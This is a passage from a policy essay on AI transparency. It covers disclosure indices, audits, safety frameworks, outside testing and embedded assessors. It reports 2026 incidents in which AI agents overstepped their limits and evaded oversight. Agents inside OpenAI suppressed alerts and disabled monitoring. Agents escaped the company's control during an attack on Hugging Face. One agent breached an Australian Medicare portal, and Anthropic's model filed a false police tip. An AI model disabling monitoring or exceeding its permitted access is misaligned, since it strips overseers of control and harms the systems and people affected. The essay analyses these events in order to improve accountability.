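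If the whole industry had been improving, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. So the first audit probably caused much of the change, although five companies is a small sample. Unlike the Index, the audits tested the products directly, so a company could not improve its result by writing a better document.

The Index measures only what companies disclose, and for a while it led them to disclose more. During the 2024 edition, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Wan and colleagues report that some also developed internal processes for answering the questions. Most of the new information concerned computing power, usage policies and the use of human labour. This information was useful, but reporting how much computing power it used does not make a company safer.

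The effect did not last, as participation and scores fell in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by four of the Index's authors, adds that ten of the 13 companies disclosed no key information about their environmental impact. Meta's score fell by almost half without any obvious commercial penalty. If a low score does companies so little commercial harm, a voluntary index depends on their goodwill.

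The Index may have had more influence through legislators. Wan and colleagues write that policymakers used the first edition in the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and in a bill in Congress. An earlier index of technology companies also had its main effect through others, in this case campaigners, who can repeat their demands long after companies have forgotten a ranking. Bommasani and colleagues describe a study by Kogen (2022) of the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights Index, which ranked 26 large companies on free expression and privacy. Kogen read internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She concluded that the ranking had clear influence and could be a useful resource for social movements.

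Public promises can help in the same way, by giving outsiders grounds for complaint that they would otherwise largely lack. According to Stanford HAI, British lawmakers questioned Google's delay in releasing its documents for Gemini 2.5 because the company had publicly committed to releasing them.

### Did disclosure restrain anyone in 2026?

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published reports of 19 cases of misconduct by its own agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). A month later, California's complaint against OpenAI counted 27 published cases, while the company had admitted more than 80 to investigators, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

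These figures come from the side that is suing, and some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial. Still, someone who relied on OpenAI's public reports would have thought such incidents were about a third as common as they were. Publishing 27 cases is better than publishing none, but readers need the total to judge whether the published cases are typical.

Disclosure helped hold OpenAI accountable. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta used the company's own publications against it. They included an October report that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major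 AI lab had identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

OpenAI has a fair complaint if its competitors had similar incidents and said less about them. That would be a reason to make the others report too, but it wouldn't excuse an attack on another company.

Four nonprofits had already sued five developers that month, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with a list of incidents reported in the press, including an intrusion into an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Its footnotes cite news organisations such as the BBC and ABC News. So people did read about these incidents, understand them and act, but they acted through the courts, which are slow and usually get involved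 only after something has gone wrong.

The Australian case also shows how much the timing of disclosure matters. An OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

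The people who run a system need to know about a breach first, because they can check what the intruder saw and close the gap. A public report three months later is useful to journalists and legislators, but it comes too late to help operators respond. There was a similar delay after Anthropic's model submitted a false tip in Philadelphia in July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reported that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Developers should have to notify the owner of an affected system as soon as they discover a breach, even if they don't yet know enough to publish a report.

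Cases in which a published safety framework restrained a developer are harder to find. OpenAI clarified the wording of its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and four companies weakened or dropped promises to pause development. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI also broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models.

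OpenAI, on the other hand, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Stopping that work is expensive, so the pause was more than a gesture. But it followed a new incident when the company was already under intense scrutiny, so it is impossible to say how much its published promises contributed.

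Frameworks may also restrain companies in ways that outsiders never see, since a company that abandons a dangerous project because of its framework is unlikely to announce it. This possibility makes it unfair to call the frameworks useless, but it isn't evidence that they work.

### What developers do not know

Bommasani and colleagues conceded that developers can disclose only what they know. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it. A rule requiring immediate disclosure would not have helped in the days before that. Better monitoring or outside testing of the system beforehand might have.

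The working group wanted more testing by people the developer doesn't employ or pay. Thousands of people are willing to look for flaws, far more than any company could hire. They come from more countries and professions than a developer's staff, so they are likely to notice different problems. They can also publish unfavorable findings without risking a contract with the developer.

These researchers can use most models, but they may not have permission to test them. Many companies' terms of service prohibit some kinds of safety research, so someone who reports a dangerous flaw may lose their account or face legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a "safe harbor", a rule that would prevent companies from punishing researchers for testing their models in good faith. Security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already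 have similar protections.

SB 53 protects whistleblowing employees but has no safe harbor for outside researchers. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to providing one. Signatories promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. But the Code is voluntary and covers only the most capable models.

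A safe harbor would also need clear limits, as the dispute over Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic shows. Testing a model through an ordinary account is much easier to defend than reading a company's salary records. A sensible law would protect that kind of testing but require the company's permission to read its records.

### Assessors inside the company

Outside researchers with ordinary accounts can't see training runs or internal models, so someone with more access has to examine them. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives OpenAI time to fix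 problems before the assessors publish them. That delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, provided there is a deadline.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four assessors on 16 November. They will examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The programme's rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication cover much of what the working group wanted to know about outside tests.

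Many safety researchers were disappointed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot seemed to offer much more restricted access than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but agreed that the programme did not meet the pledge.

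These assessors have agreements with OpenAI, so they lack the full independence the working group had in mind. They can still be very useful, as SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra showed. But assessors who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to criticise it, and the developer can decline to invite them back, so independent researchers are still necessary, even though they have less access.

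The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to form internal safety teams, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Like OpenAI's assessors, the auditors will work under contract to the companies they check. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may have to start without an agreed standard.
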